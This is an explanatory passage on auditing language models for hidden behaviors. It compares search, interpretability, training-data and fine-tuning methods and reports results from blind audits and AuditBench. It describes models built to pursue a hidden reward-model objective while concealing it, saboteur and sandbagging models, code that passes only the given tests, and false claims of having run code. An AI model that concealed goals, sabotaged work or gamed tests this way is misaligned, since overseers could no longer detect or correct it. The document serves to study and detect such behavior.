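A combined audit runs in a cycle. The auditor samples the model's replies to find a behavior worth investigating, searches for inputs that trigger it, edits those inputs to isolate the cause, and then measures how often the behavior occurs on new, realistic inputs.

Suppose the auditor of the medical chatbot doesn't yet know about the dangerous doses. An inverse search has to start from a named behavior, and the auditor could easily name the wrong one. Forward sampling reduces this risk. The auditor runs 10,000 prompts from real use and has another model read the replies for anything harmful or odd. About three replies will recommend a dangerous dose, which is enough to suggest what to search for.

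The sample may well contain no prompt with the trigger phrase, because users rarely send one. An inverse search can correct this error because it looks for inputs that cause dangerous doses, however rare they are.

The prompts that a search returns also contain text unrelated to the behavior. If the strongest prompt is a long message from a tired nurse, the auditor can't tell whether the job, the tiredness or a phrase near the end is responsible. Counterfactual edits can show which one is. The auditor can also use them to turn a single prompt into a rule, such as "any message that contains this phrase", and then search records of real use for matches.

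The final frequency estimate has to come from inputs that played no part in the search. The search selects prompts that work unusually well, so its success rate is not a usable estimate of frequency, even if the auditor runs the winning prompts again to rule out luck. For example, the worst of Angell and colleagues' rewordings was about two million times as likely to elicit a harmful reply as the original request. Running that rewording a million times would give a very precise rate for that rewording alone.

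The earlier steps can still greatly reduce the number of model runs this measurement needs. Suppose the auditor has records of 10 million real prompts and uses a text search, which requires no model runs, to find the trigger phrase in 1,000 of them. The auditor then runs the chatbot on 200 of those 1,000 prompts and gets 180 dangerous doses. The phrase therefore accounts for 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.00009, dangerous replies per prompt, with an error of about 4%. Achieving the same precision with random prompts would take about 7 million runs.

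The auditor measures the remaining prompts separately. If they still lead to a dangerous dose about once in 5,000 runs, the phrase is not the only cause, and the auditor starts another cycle from those failures.

Records of real use can also help with the first step. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how AI reviewers diagnose misbehavior across millions of conversations. Conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behavior. These conversations are therefore a good place to discover a behavior, but an auditor who measured its frequency there would probably overestimate it.

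Audits of real models don't always include every step. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model still replied in Russian when the drink was changed to champagne. Descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the researchers to look for, and find, the mismatched translations in its training data. They didn't need an inverse search because they already had prompts that caused the problem.

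### Blind audits

Researchers can test an audit on a model whose problem they know and the auditors don't. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model has a hidden objective, which is to do whatever it believes reward models will score highly. (A reward model scores another model's responses during training.)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model first learned from invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding that it was doing so.

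To succeed, an auditor has to find the objective behind the model's odd habits, not just list them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Four attempts are too few to compare tools, and the teams can't try again once they know the answer.

AI agents can replay the game many times from the same starting point. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of its attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time.

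The most important tools in these replays were training-data search and interpretability tools, which are neither forward nor inverse queries. Forward queries can reveal the habits, as when an auditor asks for an omelette recipe and gets one with chocolate. An inverse search could find more prompts that lead to chocolate. Neither kind of query connects the chocolate to the missing advice about doctors, because the connection is a reason the model learned in training. Editing the prompt doesn't help much either, since the same reason applies to every prompt. But an auditor who searches the right part of the training data for "reward model" finds the fake study almost immediately.

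Anthropic has published an open replication of this model and reports that it withstands black-box red-teaming. That fits the explanation above, but it doesn't mean black-box methods generally fail in blind audits.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit that relied mainly on forward runs. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A human auditor then used the results to classify all five models correctly in under two hours.

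On its own, the automated audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and usually scored those transcripts correctly, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into a summary. Averaging scores is the right way to measure how often a behavior occurs, but a poor way to first detect it. If five transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.02. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

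This test was fairly easy in that the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, but harder than usual in that the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Auditors can do much worse against models designed to mislead them. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors misclassified most of the models, partly because harmless decoy behaviors looked suspicious.

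### AuditBench

A single test model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, mainly to compare auditing tools. The behaviors include flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Some models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrate it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Further training taught the models not to admit to the behavior when asked. One method trained them on replies that reveal nothing, and the other, KTO, also penalized replies that confessed. Combining the two methods at each stage gives four versions of each of the 14 behaviors, or 56 models.

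The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. There were 13 configurations, including chat alone, and the agent audited every model 16 times in each configuration, for 11,648 audits in total. At the end of each audit, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit counted as a success if at least one was correct.

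| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

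The three best tools work with black-box access, provided the service allows inputs outside the usual chat format. In text completion, the target continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the target's reply. The helper model generates many varied inputs for the tool, runs them and returns the results. Since the tools barely changed the success rate without the helper model, most of the benefit seems to come from trying many different inputs.

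User sampling was especially useful for the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, a behavior that ordinary chat rarely revealed. When the target wrote messages as a user, it often claimed to work at Anthropic, much as a poisoned model leaks its trigger to Microsoft's scanner. This gave the agent a likely triggering input before it knew what behavior to look for. The agent then tested how the model treated users from different companies. With user sampling, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

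The way the behavior was trained into the model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned the behavior from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The average was 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and received KTO training. On those models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

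The overall ranking is less informative than it looks, because a tool's success rate can depend on how the audited model was trained. Text completion with the helper succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups trained on documents, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Continuing raw text closely resembles training on documents, so it isn't surprising that this tool works best on those models.

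White-box tools also did better on easier models. On the easiest group, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with KTO training, they averaged three to four points below chat.

The benchmark measures how often an audit misses a behavior but not how often it raises a false alarm. Every model has a hidden behavior, and an audit with nine wrong guesses still succeeds if the tenth is right. An auditor who knew the list of behaviors could always guess the same ten and succeed on 71% of the models without running any of them. The agent didn't have the list, so the comparison between tools is still fair, but a developer can't use the agent's success rate to judge how much to trust an individual guess.

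### Why good evidence may not help

A tool can produce evidence of the hidden behavior without helping the agent identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never tried it. Agents also used prefilling badly, often choosing opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

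Noisy tools can distract the agent from better strategies. Steering a model's internal activity toward honesty often made it report problems it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviors that ordinary chat would have revealed.

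The agent may also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given tests. An interpretability tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

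These failures are partly due to the agent's limits, so a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools. They still matter to developers evaluating a new tool, because an answer in the tool's output helps only if somebody recognizes it among everything else and tests it.

### Tools that put internal activity into words

Activation oracles answer questions about a model's internal activity, while natural language autoencoders describe that activity in words. The two are trained differently. Developers train an oracle on snapshots of activity paired with questions whose answers they already know, for example because the model had been instructed to bring up a particular subject.

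An autoencoder needs no known answers. Training reduces the average squared error between a snapshot h and ĥ(z), the version that the autoencoder's second model rebuilds from the first model's description z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as the share of variation explained:

share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average snapshot. The share is 0 if the second model always outputs the average, and 1 if it rebuilds every snapshot perfectly. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried much but not all of the information in the snapshots.

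This objective doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and some contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they test in other ways.

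Activation oracles also give false answers, and the question can suggest which false answer to give. In the same researchers' tests, rewording a question changed an oracle's scores by as much as ten percent. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, a "yes" may be only a plausible guess. An autoencoder's description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence, because the auditor didn't ask about it. The advantage of an oracle is that the auditor can ask about something specific that a general description might leave out.

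In AuditBench, activation oracles were one of the two best white-box tools on the easiest models, where they beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviors. For a model that is skeptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful audits from one to 14 out of 16. Prefilling with the helper succeeded in 15.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on the model with the hidden objective from the 2025 blind audit. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoders found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without them succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activity, some of which linked the chocolate to known biases of reward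 models.

This is a large improvement, but most attempts still failed. The tool helped agents explain the odd habits without significantly increasing the number of habits they found. The tool's output also depended on which layer of the network it read. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of an autoencoder for a later layer contained no mention of reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

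When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it did not help. They did worse with access to all the training data, because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause. The autoencoder helped in that setting.

An auditor can use a forward query to test a hypothesis from one of these tools. If the model does whatever it believes reward models prefer, telling it about a new, invented preference should change its replies. The auditor can add this information to some prompts and a similar but irrelevant statement to others, then compare the replies.

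### Testing for a behavior without finding its input

*Limited-parameter fine-tuning* tests whether a model has a hidden behavior without searching for the inputs that cause it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on a few hundred obvious examples of the behavior, but update only a small, random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't.

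For a share p of the parameters, they compute

recovered behavior = score after training a share p / score after training all the parameters

Both scores measure how strongly the model shows the behavior on new prompts. The share of parameters has to be in the right range, because no model learns anything with too few and every model learns the behavior with too many.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five models that behave badly only when their instructions say that nobody will review their replies. One, for example, stops warning users about obvious dangers. Ten black-box attacks could not distinguish these models from matching models without the hidden behaviors. When they trained 5% of the parameters, every model with a hidden behavior learned it more readily than its match. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the training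 examples were related to the hidden behaviors rather than exact examples of them.

This partly answers the existence question, since it suggests that some triggering input exists but does not identify it. The auditor still needs an inverse search to find that input and a forward test to measure how often people send it. Kane and colleagues have not measured the method's rates of missed behaviors and false alarms.

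### How the methods compare

The false alarms and misses in this table are typical problems, not the only ones.

| Method | What the auditor fixes | What it returns | Access needed | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral evaluation | Situations | Rate of a behavior | Black-box | Judge flags a harmless reply | Trigger absent from the situations |
| Rare-event estimation | Behavior and input distribution | Very small probability | Often token probabilities or weights | Extrapolation that is too high | Small group of inputs that often fail |
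| Token-by-token search | Exact output or a score | One strong prompt | Usually white-box | Gibberish that no user would send | Common prompts that fail occasionally |
| Investigator model | Description or example of a behavior | Many readable prompts | Black-box or token probabilities | Prompt that simply asks for the behavior | Arbitrary trigger phrase |
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | Opening of a conversation | Candidate triggers | White-box | Phrase that would also affect a clean model | Trigger without fixed wording |
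| Counterfactual edits | One prompt and its behavior | Part of the prompt responsible | Black-box | Reaction to an unnatural edit | Cue with a duplicate elsewhere in the prompt |
| Activation oracle | Internal activity and a question | Answer in words | White-box | Guess suggested by the question | Anything the auditor doesn't ask about |
| Natural language autoencoder | Internal activity | Description in words | White-box | Invented detail | Information at another layer or token |
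| Training-data search | Topic or phrase | Training documents | Training data | Suspicious document that had no effect | Behavior that no document describes |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Examples of a behavior | Ease of learning it | Fine-tuning | Behavior that is easy to learn anyway | Behavior the auditor has no examples of |

Combining methods helps most when they miss different things. A second behavioral evaluation that draws on the same situations as the first will probably miss the same trigger, while a scanner might find it. For the same reason, agreement between two tools is weaker evidence if both read the same internal activity.

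### Do planted behaviors stand in for natural ones?

Most of these success rates come from models in which researchers planted a behavior, because researchers can count misses only if they know what was there to find. The catalog by Chowdhury and colleagues lists behaviors that nobody planted, but it can't show how many others their search missed.

Planted behaviors may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while a behavior that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Karvonen and colleagues' results support this concern. When they edited natural prompts, interpretability tools did not help predict which edits would change the behavior.

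Planted behaviors may also be too hard to find. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess to theirs, while most released models with odd behaviors have had no such training. Taylor and colleagues note that when researchers train a behavior in directly, the model doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so an auditor can't catch it by reading that reasoning. A model that developed the same behavior by itself might leave more evidence.

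In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviors were more than twice as easy to find when researchers planted them with one combination of training methods as with another. Because the planting method matters this much, there is little reason to expect success rates on planted behaviors to apply to natural ones. The ranking of tools may not carry over either, because the best tool depended heavily on how the model was trained.

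Some methods have worked on both planted and unplanned behaviors. Bricken and colleagues' red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviors and also discovered unplanned ones in Claude 4 models before their release. Kane and colleagues tried limited-parameter fine-tuning on Gemma-3-27B, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the parameters in a small add-on was enough to bring out nearly all of this behavior in Gemma, but not in two similar models that don't normally show it.

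They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Chowdhury and colleagues' search had found prompts that cause this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the add-on's parameters, the recovered behavior was 0.64 for false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. The two methods agree, but safety training could also explain the difference. It probably discourages angry outbursts and drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about code, which could make those two behaviors harder to learn whether or not they are hidden in the model.

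Auditors can estimate how many natural behaviors they have missed by comparing the results of two methods, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one method finds 40 odd behaviors in a model, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second method found 30% of the behaviors on the first list. If it also found 30% of all the model's odd behaviors, the model has about 100, and the two methods together missed 42. This calculation assumes that each method finds behaviors independently of the other. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to find the behaviors that are easiest to elicit.
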